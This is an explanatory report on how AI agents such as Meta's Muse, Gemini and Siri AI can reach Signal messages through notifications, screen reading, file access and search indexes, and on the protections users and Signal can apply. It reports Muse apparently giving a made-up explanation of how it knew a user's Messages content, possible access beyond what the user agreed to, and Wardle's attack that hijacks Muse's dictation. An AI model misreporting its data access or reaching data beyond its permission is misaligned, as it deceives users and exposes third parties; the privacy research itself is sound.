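The tests show that Muse could get the text of Signal messages on Android and on the Mac, since one success on each system is enough to establish this. Meta also explained the access in its reply rather than denying it, so it matters less that Signal, which has an obvious interest in the result, helped with the tests.

The tests don't establish how often Muse succeeds. Paul mentions one Android phone and one Apple laptop, but gives no models, software versions, wording of the requests or number of attempts. Without a published protocol, nobody can calculate a success rate or repeat the tests exactly. This matters most for the iPhone result, because a few failed requests can't show that every request would fail. Bot Mutiny reasonably treats that result as true of the tested setup, not of every future device or version.

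The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, whereas the employee says Muse brought up her sister's message without being asked. The tests make her account much more believable because they show that Muse could access the text. They don't show how often Muse looks through notifications without a request, or whether it keeps the ones it doesn't mention.

The tests also cannot measure the effect of Signal's new block, because Reuters published them two days before Signal announced it. No one has published a repeat with the block on, so its likely effect has to be inferred from how each route works.

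### What the block could have changed

The block would have changed nothing on the Android phone. Even if Bob always kept Screen security on, Muse would still receive Alice's message whenever its text appeared in a notification preview. Bot Mutiny likewise cautions against treating the screenshot blocks as a confirmed fix for notification access. Signal announced the block so soon after the news about Muse that a reader could easily mistake it for the remedy.

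The block could help against a third-party Android agent that used screenshots instead, but perhaps only if the user had already turned on Screen security, because Signal's detector may not notice such an agent. The Reuters tests found no sign that Muse used screenshots on Android, and notification access made them unnecessary.

On the Mac, a reliable block might have stopped Muse from reading the messages if the agent was using screenshots. If Muse was getting the text through the accessibility permission, a block on screenshots alone would probably have made it clumsier without keeping the messages from it. To find out which method Muse was using, the testers would have had to turn off the screen recording permission, leave accessibility on and ask again.

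On the iPhone, Muse failed even without the block. Block Siri AI may be useful against Apple's own agent, but these tests don't suggest that an iPhone user needed it against Muse.

### Gemini and Device Assistance

According to EFF, Google's built-in agent, Gemini, can also read notifications, through a feature called Device Assistance. If Bob asks Gemini what messages have come in, it can presumably answer from the notifications without a Signal window open and without trying to read the screen, which Signal could detect.

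Someone who has decided not to install Muse may therefore still have an agent on the phone that can read Signal previews. Reuters did not report testing Gemini, so there is no comparable evidence of how it handles these previews. Neither Muse nor Gemini can get a message's text from a notification if Signal never includes it.

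## Stored files, search indexes and app connections

An agent that can search a device's storage doesn't have to wait for a notification or an open chat. Whittaker doesn't specify what such an agent might find. It could be Signal's message database, which Signal encrypts, or a photo someone saved from a chat, which Signal can't control.

### The database and its key

Signal keeps messages in a database file and encrypts the whole file. To show a chat, the app needs the database's key, which is also on the device. An agent that copied only the database would get unreadable data, so the security of stored messages depends largely on how well each operating system protects the key.

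On phones, Signal relies on the system's built-in secure storage, which is the Keychain on the iPhone and the Keystore on Android. Both are designed to let only Signal use what it stores there.

The desktop app was much less secure until 2024, because it kept the key in an ordinary text file that any program able to read the user's files could open. Critics had complained about this since 2018, but Signal argued that anyone who could read those files already controlled the computer. After a public row in July 2024, Signal began encrypting the key with a secret that the operating system holds.

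The old defence made some sense against malware but would be a poor answer to AI agents, because a user may give an agent access to every file on a computer that nobody has attacked.

The fix works better on a Mac than on Windows. A Mac prompts the user before letting another app use Signal's secret. Windows protects the secret from other accounts on the computer, but not from other programs the same person runs.

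### Why computers are more open than phones

On phones, the sandbox strictly limits an app's access to other apps' data. Even if Bob installed Muse on his iPhone and agreed to every request, it couldn't read his email or his encrypted messages from iMessage or WhatsApp, according to Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*. No iPhone permission gives a third-party app that access. The same should be true of Signal. Android users can give an app broad access to shared storage, such as the downloads folder, but this doesn't include other apps' private folders.

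Computers have traditionally let programs share files freely, but Apple has gradually restricted this on the Mac. Apps now need the user's consent to read the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. Full Disk Access is a much broader permission that gives an app access to almost everything on the startup drive. Apple meant it for backup programs, but many other apps use it too. Gruber thinks many Mac owners approve such requests because they assume that a Mac, like an iPhone, won't let them allow anything truly dangerous.

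macOS 27, which came out in September 2026, made some of the barriers stronger. A sandboxed Mac app keeps its data in a folder called a container. Earlier versions of macOS asked the user when one developer's app tried to read another's container. The new version refuses without asking, according to Crosley, in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, and users who want to allow it must do so in the privacy settings.

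Many Mac programs are not sandboxed and keep their data in ordinary folders. In *Crossing the Golden Gate*, the security researcher Reguła (2026) reports discovering by accident that macOS 27 protects some of these folders too. A program without Full Disk Access could not list the contents of Firefox's folder but could list those of MacPass, a password manager.

Apple decides which apps get this protection. The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026) published the first list in August, and Discord was the only chat app on it. In September, MacSouverain's *macOS 27 verrouille tes données, sans le dire* (2026) counted eight apps (Discord, four browsers and three cryptocurrency wallets), which did not include Signal.

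Signal may not need to be on the list. Mysk's *CVE-2026-28910* (2026) describes a macOS flaw that exposed apps' containers to malicious code, and gives Signal as an example of an app with a protected container. If the desktop app keeps its messages in that container, macOS already denies other apps access by default.

The list could still help against agents with Full Disk Access. MacSouverain infers from how the new protection works that it stops even those programs, though Apple doesn't promise this and Reguła's test didn't cover it. Apple can add apps to the list without releasing a new version of macOS. However, a commenter on Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* complained that the protection kept them from editing Firefox files that are meant to be edited by hand.

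### Muse and Apple's Messages app

AI systems already read stored chats on the Mac when users let them. OpenAI offers a plugin that connects ChatGPT to Apple's Messages app and requires Full Disk Access to set up, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. OpenAI says the messages stay on the computer by default. The privacy company Proton warned that the plugin also exposes people who never use ChatGPT.

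In September a dispute began over whether Muse had read stored chats without permission. Soon after Meta released Muse for the Mac, Inc. columnist Jason Aten posted screenshots in which Muse asked about a conversation he was having in Messages. Aten said he hadn't given it access. Muse said it had seen notification previews and had not been reading his texts. When he asked how it received the previews, it had no good answer. Tsai (2026) quotes this account from The Verge in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse*.

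Aten then wrote in Inc. that Muse had accessed and uploaded his Messages database without permission. Meta denied this, and its spokesperson Andy Stone said Muse can read Messages only if the user has granted Full Disk Access and turned on Muse's own Messages Connector. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reports Aten's reply that he had explicitly declined to connect Messages but later found it enabled in Muse's settings.

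The software developer Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested the part of Meta's defence that depends on macOS. Reece's Mac app, like Muse, runs outside the sandbox. Reece added code that tried to open the Messages database, and macOS blocked it because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. Reece then tried to reach the database through another program that had this access, and macOS displayed a request for permission to control that program. Reece thinks Aten would have noticed the request.

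Another Mac developer, Jeff Johnson, recorded what happens when someone opens Muse for the first time. The app can open the right page of the system settings, but only the user can turn on Full Disk Access there. Johnson concluded that if Muse uploaded the database, Aten must have granted the permission at some point. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, agrees that Aten probably did so and either forgot or didn't understand what he was approving.

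The most likely explanation is that the user tapped through a long setup and misunderstood one of the steps. Two failed attempts don't rule out a flaw in macOS, but a flaw that let any app read people's messages would be serious, and Meta would be taking a huge risk by building a popular product on it.

### What remains unexplained

The macOS checks can't show why Aten found the Messages Connector enabled, because that switch is part of Muse. It could have been on because of a mistake by Aten, a confusing setup screen or a fault in Meta's software. Reece's test would have had the same result in each case.

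The order of events is also unclear. Heer, who found Aten's description confusing, thinks the second column suggests that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and then off, and that Muse could still read Messages data afterwards. Heer says this might indicate a security problem in macOS. But Muse may have copied the messages while it had access. Turning off a permission stops an app from reading more files but doesn't remove copies it has already sent elsewhere. If Muse had information from messages that arrived after Aten turned the permission off, earlier copying would not explain it.

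Muse's own explanation doesn't help much in settling whether it had permission to read the messages. Reece believes Muse made up the story about notification previews when it explained how it got them.

A record of which files Muse opened would have settled most of these questions. Tsai complains that macOS gives users no way to see what an app has done with Full Disk Access. An app could request it to search a user's email, then also read their messages, and the user would have no easy way to find out.

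### What Full Disk Access would expose in Signal

If Aten had been using Signal, Full Disk Access alone would probably not have been enough to read the chats. Apple's Messages database has no separate key, so a program that can open the file can read the chats in it. To read Signal's database, the program would also need a key, and macOS would ask the user before letting the program use the secret that protects that key. People who approve every request might approve that one too, but they would at least see that it mentions Signal. A request for Full Disk Access doesn't show which chats the program could read.

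Such broad access also makes an agent attractive to attackers. The security researcher Patrick Wardle found that another program on the same Mac could change a hidden setting in Muse and redirect the user's dictation to an attacker's server. The attacker could then capture spoken prompts and the token that gives access to the user's Muse account. Wardle called it trivial to turn Muse into "the ultimate backdoor". The attack requires a malicious program already on the Mac, but that program might reach far more data through Muse than macOS would let it read directly.

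On 2 October, Apple said some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed users' files and messages without the users fully understanding this. It said the practice could also compromise the privacy of the people those users communicate with. The statement did not name Meta.

*Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the new controls, which appeared in November in a test version of macOS 27.3. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default is now to select particular folders. To give the app access to everything, the user must confirm each type of data separately and then enter a password. Backup programs can apply for an exemption.

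This is an improvement for someone who wants an agent to organise one folder of invoices, because the agent no longer needs access to the rest of the drive. It is less useful to people who have already granted full access, because permissions granted before the update stay in force. A person who gave Muse Full Disk Access in September won't see the new warnings unless they remove the permission and grant it again. Tsai also notes that an app still can't specify to macOS which folders it needs, so it has to give the user instructions and rely on them to choose correctly.

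### Copies that leave Signal

An agent doesn't need Signal's database if the same information is somewhere easier to reach. Suppose Alice sends Bob a photo of a contract and he saves it to his phone's photo library. Signal's own copy is still protected, but any app with permission to see Bob's photos can open the saved one. The saved photo remains even if Alice set her message to disappear after a day, and Signal doesn't tell her that he saved it.

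Similarly, a document that Bob saves from Signal to his Mac's Downloads folder has only that folder's protection. An assistant that summarises documents has a good reason to ask for access to the folder, and Bob may agree while thinking of his bank statements rather than the files other people have sent him.

Text can also be copied out of Signal. If Bob pastes part of a chat into a note or an email, an agent with access to his notes or email can read it. A readable export would be worse, because one file could contain years of conversation.

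Backups are safer because Signal encrypts them. An agent that found a backup would also need the recovery key, a long code that the user has to keep. But people may save this code in a note or screenshot on the same device, where an agent could find both. Signal leaves its messages out of iCloud backups of an iPhone. Apple's Messages app is more exposed because, as Heer points out, iCloud device backups include its conversations by default in a form that Apple can decrypt.

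The screenshot block can prevent one kind of copy, but only while it is on. Screenshots that people took before the update, or take while the block is paused, remain in their photo libraries.

### Search indexes

Phones and computers keep an index of their contents so that each search doesn't have to read everything. On Apple devices, this search is called Spotlight. An app can add its own content to the index, so a search from the home screen can find an email or a note without the user opening the app that contains it.

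In iOS 27, Apple has combined Spotlight with Siri AI. *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026) explains that people who pull down on the screen to look for an app or contact are now also using Siri. An index built for finding things can therefore also help an assistant answer questions about them.

Signal's fairly simple defence is to keep message text out of the index. Spotlight can't read the encrypted database by itself, so Signal would have to supply the text. There is no published evidence that Signal does.

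Copies of Signal chats are harder to control than the chats in the app. Apple's software can recognise words in pictures, so a search can find an old screenshot of a Signal chat by the text in it. Adding Signal to Apple's Excluded Apps presumably doesn't cover these screenshots, because they are now in the Photos app.

### Gemini's Connected Apps

Google's Connected Apps feature lets Gemini work with other apps and services that the user has linked to it. Signal does not support this, so Bob can't link his Signal account to Gemini. This is the easiest route to a chat for Signal to close, because it only has to avoid building the connection.

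Gemini can connect to Google's own services, including Gmail and Google Drive, so it can still reach copies saved there. If Bob forwards Alice's contract to his Gmail account, Gemini may be able to find it even though Signal refuses to connect to Gemini.

### How good the evidence is

No one appears to have published a case of an AI agent reading Signal's own database. *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) summarises the Reuters tests, in which there is no sign that Muse opened Signal's files. The Messages dispute and OpenAI's plugin show that a database on a Mac can be a practical source for an agent, but Apple's Messages database lacks the encryption that Signal adds.

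Saved copies are a more plausible route, although there is no published case of this involving Signal either. An agent would need only ordinary access to photos, documents or email, which many people grant because they want help with them. It could then read a contract saved from a Signal chat with no indication of where it came from.

The evidence is most limited for built-in agents. Reece could test macOS from the outside because it can refuse a third-party app's attempt to read a protected file. Built-in agents may not need permission, and Heer expects Apple to exempt Siri from the permission requests that other agents face. A test with an ordinary app therefore can't show whether Siri reads Signal's files.

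Researchers could test whether an assistant can reach Signal messages through storage or an index by putting an unusual sentence in a chat, turning off notification previews, closing the app and asking the assistant about it the next day. If the assistant could repeat the sentence, that would be strong evidence of such a route. If it couldn't, the researchers would know only that it had not used such a route to answer that question.

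## Which settings a user can change, and why they do not cover a whole conversation

Bob can close most of these routes on his own devices, but his settings don't change anything on Alice's phone. Some of the settings are in Signal and others are in the operating system. A few overlap, so he doesn't need all of them.

A user should test each setting on harmless text, because if the test fails, an assistant receives whatever is on the screen. Signal's Note to Self, a chat that only the user sees, works well for screen tests. To test notifications, the user needs a friend to send a harmless message.

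### Signal's screen setting

On an iPhone with iOS 27, Block Siri AI is in Signal's privacy settings. It is on by default, though the user may have turned it off to save a screenshot. On Android, the user taps the profile picture, then Privacy, and turns on Screen security. Doing this now is better than waiting for Signal to detect an assistant, because on some phones it never will. On Windows 11, Screen security is under Privacy in the desktop app.

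When the setting is on, the user can't take screenshots in Signal, and on Windows some assistive software may stop working properly. The user can check the setting by trying to take a screenshot. If a picture of the chat appears in the photo library, the setting is off. On Android, a failed attempt is good evidence that assistants can't read the chat, because the marker that blocks screenshots also withholds the text from them. On an iPhone, a failed attempt doesn't show whether Siri AI can get the text without a screenshot.

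### Signal's notification previews

An Android user can change what notifications contain by tapping the profile picture, then Notifications, then Show. On an iPhone, the user taps Settings before Notifications. The options range from showing both the sender's name and the full message to showing neither, according to EFF's *How to: Use Signal*. The guide recommends changing this in Signal rather than in the phone's settings, partly because the Signal setting also controls what the phone's AI summaries receive.

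Hiding message text in notifications is probably the most useful change on the list. It keeps the text from Muse, Gemini and Apple's notification summaries, and it doesn't depend on any of those companies. The user has to open Signal to read a message, which is a nuisance for anyone who gets many. If Bob hides the text but keeps the names, an agent can still learn that Alice wrote to him and when.

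If the setting works, the friend's test message should produce a notification that doesn't show the message text, even when the phone is unlocked. Changing the setting does not affect notifications that arrived earlier or any copies an agent made of them.

### Excluded Apps on iOS 27.2 and macOS 27

Apple added the Excluded Apps list to the iPhone with iOS 27.2 on 26 October 2026. The list controls which apps Siri, Search and suggestions can access. To add Signal, the user opens Siri in Settings, taps Excluded Apps, then Add Apps, and chooses Signal. macOS 27 has the same setting in System Settings.

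Some iPhone owners don't need the Excluded Apps setting because their phones don't have Siri AI. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (anoni.net community, 2026) explains that Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later and that Apple doesn't offer it on iPhones in the EU or mainland China.

Signal's Block Siri AI setting prevents all screenshots in the app, including the user's own, while Apple's Excluded Apps setting still lets the user take them. Excluded Apps should also stop Siri AI from reading Signal without a screenshot, which Block Siri AI may not do, but it relies entirely on Apple to keep its own assistant out.

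Someone who doesn't need screenshots should turn on both settings. Someone who often needs them could exclude Signal and turn off Block Siri AI. Whittaker warns that turning it off may expose chats to AI agents, but the risk from Siri AI should be much smaller if Signal is on Apple's list.

Siri can't help with an app that the user has excluded. EFF gives the example of a user who excludes Apple's Messages and can no longer ask Siri AI to read out messages or reply to them. Onscreen Awareness also stops working in excluded apps. To test this on an iPhone, the user can pause Block Siri AI for ten minutes, open Note to Self and ask Siri what is on the screen. Without the pause, either Block Siri AI or the exclusion could be the reason Siri refuses.

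EFF sees the lost features as a sign that the setting works. Their loss is decent evidence of what Siri will answer, but outsiders can't see whether another part of the system still reads the app.

### Why EFF welcomed it

EFF had asked for such a setting in Encrypt It Already, a campaign it started earlier in 2026. As Klosowski recalls, EFF wanted users to have a simple way to keep the operating system's AI out of an app, even if they lost some features. It asked partly because it worried about chats leaving the phone for cloud processing.

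When Siri AI came out in September, users who wanted to keep it out of one app had to change several settings, and none of them stopped Onscreen Awareness. They could block it completely only by turning Siri AI off. Excluded Apps replaced these steps with a single list.

Excluded Apps still falls short of another of EFF's demands, that AI built into a device should never have access to encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in. Siri AI may read Signal until the user adds the app to the list. People who install iOS 27.2 and never open the list may end up with less privacy than before, because the update also gave Siri AI new sources, such as voicemails and Safari's browsing history.

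### Gemini's screen context

On Android, the user opens the Gemini app and taps the profile picture, then Settings, then Screen context. Google's *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app* lists two switches, "Use text from screen" and "Use screenshot". Both need to be off, since either the text or the picture is enough to reveal a chat. EFF's October post describes a single option, "Use screen and app data", under Device controls, so the menu may look different on some phones.

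The switches apply to every app, and according to EFF, Google offers no way to turn screen context off for Signal alone. EFF wants Google to add one. Until then, a user who likes asking Gemini about web pages has to give that up to stop Gemini from automatically reading Signal. To check that the switches are off, the user can open a harmless picture and ask Gemini what is on the screen without tapping any of its suggestions.

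It is less clear whether the switches apply when the user deliberately shows Gemini the screen. The anoni.net community reports that the switches don't affect "Ask about…", a suggestion that appears when someone opens Gemini over another app. Android Authority's *Gemini stops making you manually hit 'Ask about screen'* (2025) also describes the switches as a control on automatic reading. But Google's *Get started with the Gemini mobile app* tells people who tap a similar button, Add this screen, to make sure both switches are on. The two buttons may work differently, or Google may have changed one of them.

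It is safest to assume that asking Gemini manually still works, and to avoid doing so while a Signal chat is on screen. Most of Gemini's other suggestions are riskier to tap than "Ask about…" because they submit the screen's contents immediately. Holding a finger on one of them brings up an option to turn off immediate submission.

Signal's Screen security is the better setting to use. It should hide the chat however the user opens Gemini, and it leaves screen context working in other apps. Turning off screen context is mainly useful to people who want to keep taking screenshots in Signal.

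### Gemini's Device Assistance

Gemini can read notifications if Device Assistance is on. EFF says users can find it in Gemini's settings under Personal Intelligence, then Connected Apps. Timers and other basic features also need Device Assistance, so EFF thinks most people already have it on.

Turning off Device Assistance would disable Bob's timers, which is a lot to give up to protect one app. He can leave it on and hide the message text in Signal's notifications instead, so that Gemini has no message text to read there. He would need to turn Device Assistance off only if he wanted to see Signal's previews without Gemini reading them. To test either choice, he can ask Gemini to read out his latest notifications after the friend's message arrives.

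### The permissions of third-party agents

Anyone who has installed an agent such as Muse should check its permissions in the operating system as well as the agent's own list of connected apps. On Android, the important permissions are notification access and accessibility. On a Mac, they are accessibility, screen recording and Full Disk Access.

macOS 27.2 combines several of these powers in one switch, Device Control and Data Access. An app with this permission can record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app, according to Chance Miller of the news site 9to5Mac, whom Hackett quotes in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (2026). The user has to allow all of it or none. In macOS 27.3, Apple is separating assistive software from automation tools and letting users choose which apps an automation tool may control. Miller's example is an app that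 can use Mail but not Messages, and the same choice should be possible for Signal. This version was still in testing on 4 December, when Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, described its controls for access to particular folders.

Removing a permission stops the agent from doing anything that depends on it. An agent without the accessibility permission can't fill in forms in other apps, for example. To test whether the agent can still read the chat, Bob can ask it to read out the friend's latest message on Signal. A correct answer proves that it still can. A refusal or a wrong answer is weaker evidence that it can't, since agents sometimes fail at things they are able to do.

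### What each setting leaves open

| Route | Setting | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen capture | Block Siri AI on iPhone; Screen security on Android and Windows 11 | No screenshots in Signal | No block on the Mac; notifications |
| Notifications | Signal's Notifications > Show, without message text | The user must open Signal to read messages | Copies of earlier notifications |
| Siri AI and Apple's search | Excluded Apps | Siri can't help with Signal | Third-party agents; files saved outside Signal |
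| Gemini reading the screen by itself | Use text from screen and Use screenshot, both off | The feature stops in every app | Probably asking by hand |
| Gemini reading notifications | Device Assistance off | No timers or other basic features | Other apps with notification access |
| Third-party agents | The agent's permissions in the operating system | The agent can do less | Copies the agent already has |

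### The user's other devices

Signal messages also appear on every computer or tablet linked to the account, and the settings on a phone don't protect those copies. Signal wrote in 2025 that its Windows setting was local to the computer. Bob may have chosen the right settings on his iPhone but forgotten an old laptop that still receives his chats.

Signal lists these devices under Linked Devices, which is in the profile picture menu on Android and in Settings on an iPhone. Linking one requires a PIN, fingerprint or face scan, so a stranger is unlikely to have added one. According to EFF's guide, it is more likely that someone linked a shared device, such as a family iPad, and forgot about it. Unlinking a computer is the surest way to keep new messages off it.

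On a Mac, where Signal has no screenshot block, removing an agent's permissions should stop that agent from reading chats. If Bob wants the agent to keep working there, he can unlink Signal from the Mac instead.

### The other people in the chat

Alice's messages are only as private as the devices on which Bob reads them. He may have turned the block off or given an agent notification access. He may also read Signal on a Mac, or on an Android phone where Signal can't detect an assistant. He might have good reasons for any of these choices, such as needing screenshots as evidence.

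Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* points out that even before AI, a contact's choices could expose messages on Signal or any other encrypted app. It sensibly advises readers to ask whether the person they are talking to will respect their privacy. Agents have made that question harder to answer, because a friend who would never forward a chat can now expose it without knowing, as the Meta employee seems to have done with her sister's message.

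Signal doesn't show Alice which settings Bob uses, so she has to ask him. Specific questions are better, because Bob may not know whether an AI system can read his chats, but he can easily say whether his notifications show message text, whether he reads Signal on a Mac and whether he has installed an agent.

### A group of ten

The risk is much greater in groups, because an AI agent can read the chat from just one exposed device. A calculation can illustrate how quickly the risk grows with group size, but it has to use invented probabilities because nobody has measured how many Signal users have protected their devices.

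Suppose that a group has ten members with one device each. Each device has a 95% chance of being protected, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are protected is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance that at least one is exposed is therefore

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or about 40%.

If each device has a 99% chance of being protected, the figure falls to about 10%. "Exposed" here means that an agent could read the chat on that device, not that one has.

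If Bob is one of the ten and makes certain that his own device is protected, while the other nine stay at 95%, the risk to the group falls only from 40% to about 37%. The same step helps more in a chat with Alice alone, where it cuts the risk from almost 10% to 5%.

Linked devices also increase the risk. If each of the ten members also uses a computer with the same 95% chance of being protected, the chance that at least one of the twenty devices is unprotected rises to about 64%.

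One weak device can add more risk than all the others combined. If nine members each have a 99% chance of keeping the chat private and the tenth has only a 50% chance, the risk that at least one of them exposes it is about 54%. Persuading the tenth member to hide message previews or stop reading the group on a Mac would reduce that risk more than any extra precautions the other nine could take.

Real devices aren't independent, because friends often have similar phones and follow the same advice. A group may therefore be entirely protected or have several exposed members at once. With the same 95% average, this lowers the chance that at least one device is exposed. If all ten devices were always in the same state, that chance would be only 5%, but any exposure would affect all ten. The 40% figure assumes independence, so it only illustrates the risk and isn't an estimate for any real group.

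A smaller group is safer, or at least no less safe, under either assumption. To discuss something sensitive, members can start a separate chat with only the people who need to know.

### What disappearing messages change

Disappearing messages limit how much an agent can find later. If Alice and Bob's messages vanish after a day, an agent that Bob installs next month can't scroll back through this month's conversation. The timer also applies on Alice's side and on linked devices, so it reduces what an agent can read even on a device Alice can't check.

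The disappearing-message timer can't delete a copy that an agent has already made. Bob's countdown starts when he opens the message, not when Alice sends it, according to EFF's guide. A notification preview can therefore reach an agent before the timer starts. If Bob leaves the message unopened for a week, it stays on his phone for that week plus whatever time Alice chose.

The same is true of photos that Signal removes after one viewing, because a screenshot taken during that viewing remains.

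A timer of a day or less also keeps messages that Bob has opened out of Signal's backups, which omit messages due to disappear within 24 hours.

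## What Signal asks of Apple, Google and Microsoft

Signal runs on both Alice's and Bob's phones, so a protection that Signal could turn on by itself would cover both ends of their chat. Signal has no such protection for most routes to a message, because the operating system controls those routes and lets either the user or nobody block them. In the 20 November post, Whittaker asks Apple, Google and Microsoft to let app developers block them.

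### The demands

Signal's main demand is an opt-out that lets developers exclude their apps from AI data access. Whittaker wants it to be easy to use and well documented, and to cover both accessing and processing data. The post's explicitly non-exhaustive list includes screen reading, filesystem access, notifications, APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) and other operating system frameworks. The opt-out also has to work "without undermining the core utility of an application".

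That condition rules out most of what Signal can do today. Signal can block screenshots, but then users can't take them either. It could remove the text from every notification, but then people would have to open the app to read even a short message.

Whittaker also asks for better documentation and technical specifications of how the agents work, particularly how they get data and what they do with it.

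Whittaker also sees a growing need for tools to stop third-party agents such as Muse from using the deep permissions that users grant during setup. She objects that many of these agents use accessibility settings as a "skeleton key". The post doesn't say who should build the tools or how they should work. They would have to differ from the opt-out for built-in agents, at least technically. Apple can program Siri AI to skip Signal, but it can't reprogram Muse, so it would have to withhold the data in a way that Meta can't get around.

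Signal made a less specific version of the main demand in May 2025, when it wrote in a post about Recall that developers must always be able to deny the operating system's AI access to sensitive information in their apps.

EFF campaigned for a slightly different control, which users would set for each app, as they do for location. Smalley similarly described Signal's demand as an easy way for users to opt out, but Whittaker called for a developer opt-out in her post. Bob would have to know about a user permission and decide to use it, whereas Signal could turn on a developer opt-out for him and for everyone he writes to.

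### What an opt-out would have to do

Whittaker doesn't specify how the opt-out would work on each route. The table lists what it would need to do to meet the conditions in the post.

| Route | What the opt-out would have to do | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Keep text and images from agents while the user's own screenshots and screen readers still work | The operating system, when it prepares the screen's contents for an assistant |
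| Notifications | Show the user the preview but leave its text out of what agents receive | The operating system's notification service |
| Accessibility permission | Admit screen readers and refuse agents | The operating system, with some check on which programs are assistive |
| Stored files | Keep agents out of Signal's folder, even those with broad access to files | The operating system's file permissions |
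| Search and app connections | Treat Signal as closed unless it supplies data | Mostly Signal, by supplying nothing |
| Other people's devices | Apply by default wherever Signal runs | The operating system on each device |

Apple, Google and Microsoft would do nearly all the enforcing, and all three make AI agents themselves. Signal could test whether an assistant repeats a sentence from a chat, but it would have to trust the companies about what happens deeper in the system. This would still be better than the current situation on the iPhone, where Signal seems to depend on a method Apple doesn't support. If Apple published a switch and Siri AI ignored it, Signal could say that Apple had broken a promise.

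The opt-out would cover only data inside the app. Once Bob saves a photo from Signal, it belongs to his photo library, where an exclusion for Signal's data might not apply.

### The tools Android developers have now

Android already has several of the necessary parts. FLAG_SECURE, the marker behind Screen security, hides a window's text and image from an assistant, but it also blocks the user's screenshots.

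Android 15 added a narrower marker for sensitive content. According to Google's developer documentation, an app can put it on a single element, such as a card number, and Android then protects the whole window while someone is sharing or recording the screen. At other times, the user can take screenshots as usual. This is close to what Signal wants, but the protection starts with a screen-sharing session, and an assistant that takes one screenshot to answer a question doesn't start one.

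Since version 14, Android has let apps make elements visible only to accessibility services whose makers declare that they help people with disabilities. Google says that TalkBack, its own screen reader, is unaffected. In principle, Signal could mark every message this way to block an agent with the accessibility permission without blocking blind users.

Whittaker's post doesn't mention this marker, so it's unclear whether Signal uses it or has found a fault with it. One weakness is that the marker relies on the maker of the service to make the declaration truthfully. Google says its malware scanner, Play Protect, ensures that apps from the Play Store do so, but that assurance doesn't cover apps from elsewhere. The marker also wouldn't have changed the result of the Reuters test on Android, because Muse read notifications in that test.

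An Android developer can mark a notification as private, but this setting only controls what the lock screen shows. Apps with notification access still receive the text. Google has solved a similar problem for one-time passcodes, the short codes that banks send to confirm a login. Since Android 15, the system has hidden these codes from most apps with notification access while still showing them to the user. To meet Signal's demand for notifications, Google would have to let developers hide the text of any notification they choose in the same way, including from Gemini.

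### Windows and Apple's systems

Microsoft's DRM marker keeps Signal's windows out of Recall and all other screenshots, and may interfere with screen readers and magnifiers. It has no effect on files. Windows doesn't stop a program from reading the files of other programs run by the same person, so an opt-out that covered stored files would need a new barrier between programs as well as a new setting.

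Apple gives developers partial control. iPhone developers can choose not to give Siri AI labels for what is on an app's screen, and they can keep the app's text out of Spotlight's index. Either way, the user loses only Siri's help with that app. But Apple's support staff know of no public interface for blocking screenshots, and only the user can add an app to Excluded Apps. On the Mac, Signal has found no reliable way to block screenshots.

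File access on the Mac is the route where Apple already does most of what Signal asks. macOS 27 denies an app access to another developer's containers by default, so Signal doesn't have to request the protection. Crosley explains that macOS sets this boundary by Team ID, the code that identifies an app's developer. Programs from the same developer can still share data, so the protection doesn't stop Signal's own software from working.

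### Why documentation matters

Without documentation, Signal can't tell how well its existing protections work. If Apple stated whether Siri AI can read an app's text without a screenshot or a label, Signal would know whether Block Siri AI leaves a gap. A useful specification would also cover what makes an assistant start reading, where it sends the text and how long it keeps it.

EFF ran into the same problem when it tried to find out how Gemini handled notifications. At the time, Gemini read them through a feature called Utilities, and EFF found nothing in Google's documentation about what information Utilities collected, stored or sent to Google. Google told EFF that it "builds technical data protections that safeguard user data", which doesn't answer the question. Google lets users view their Gemini history, but EFF found entries as vague as "Prompted a Communications query".

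Apple was clearer, stating that models on the device generate its notification summaries and that when someone asks Siri to read out unread messages, the contents of those messages don't go to Apple's servers. However, EFF found the explanation of how Siri handles messages only in a press release. Developers can't safely design an app around a press release, because Apple has no obligation to update it when the software changes.

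Apple's documentation of its own security features has gaps too. After macOS 27 stopped asking users about access to other developers' data, Apple's guidance on one kind of shared folder still described the old permission request, according to Crosley. A developer who followed that guidance would see only what looked like a missing file. Reguła, whom Tsai quotes, hadn't seen the new protection for Firefox's folder documented anywhere. These features protect users, so Apple had no obvious reason to hide them. Some of the poor documentation Signal complains of may come from haste rather than secrecy, which would make it easier to fix.

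The demand for a specification is hard to object to, because a specification would take no feature away from users and give no company an advantage over a rival agent. But it wouldn't keep any agent out, and outsiders would still have to test whether it was accurate.

### Apple's new permissions for agents on the Mac

Apple has recently taken steps to address third-party agents, but only on the Mac. On 2 October it said it would ensure that users could grant Full Disk Access "only" through "very explicit user action", citing the dangers of AI agents (Voorhees, 2026, *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*). The controls arrived on 16 November in the second test version of macOS 27.3, along with a change to the permission that lets one program operate others.

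Apple is splitting that permission, the Device Control and Data Access switch of macOS 27.2, into two settings. One, still called Accessibility, is intended for assistive software, whose developers can request an entitlement, a formal approval to use the capability. The other, System & App Protection Override, is for automation tools, including agents. The user can let such a tool control particular apps, or can override the Mac's protections altogether. In the second case, the tool can see every window, even in the background, and record every keystroke, according to an Apple support page quoted in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS* (Heer, 2026).

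*Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that users can also require an app to ask every time it needs access. An indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another. As with Full Disk Access, an agent keeps any permission it already has.

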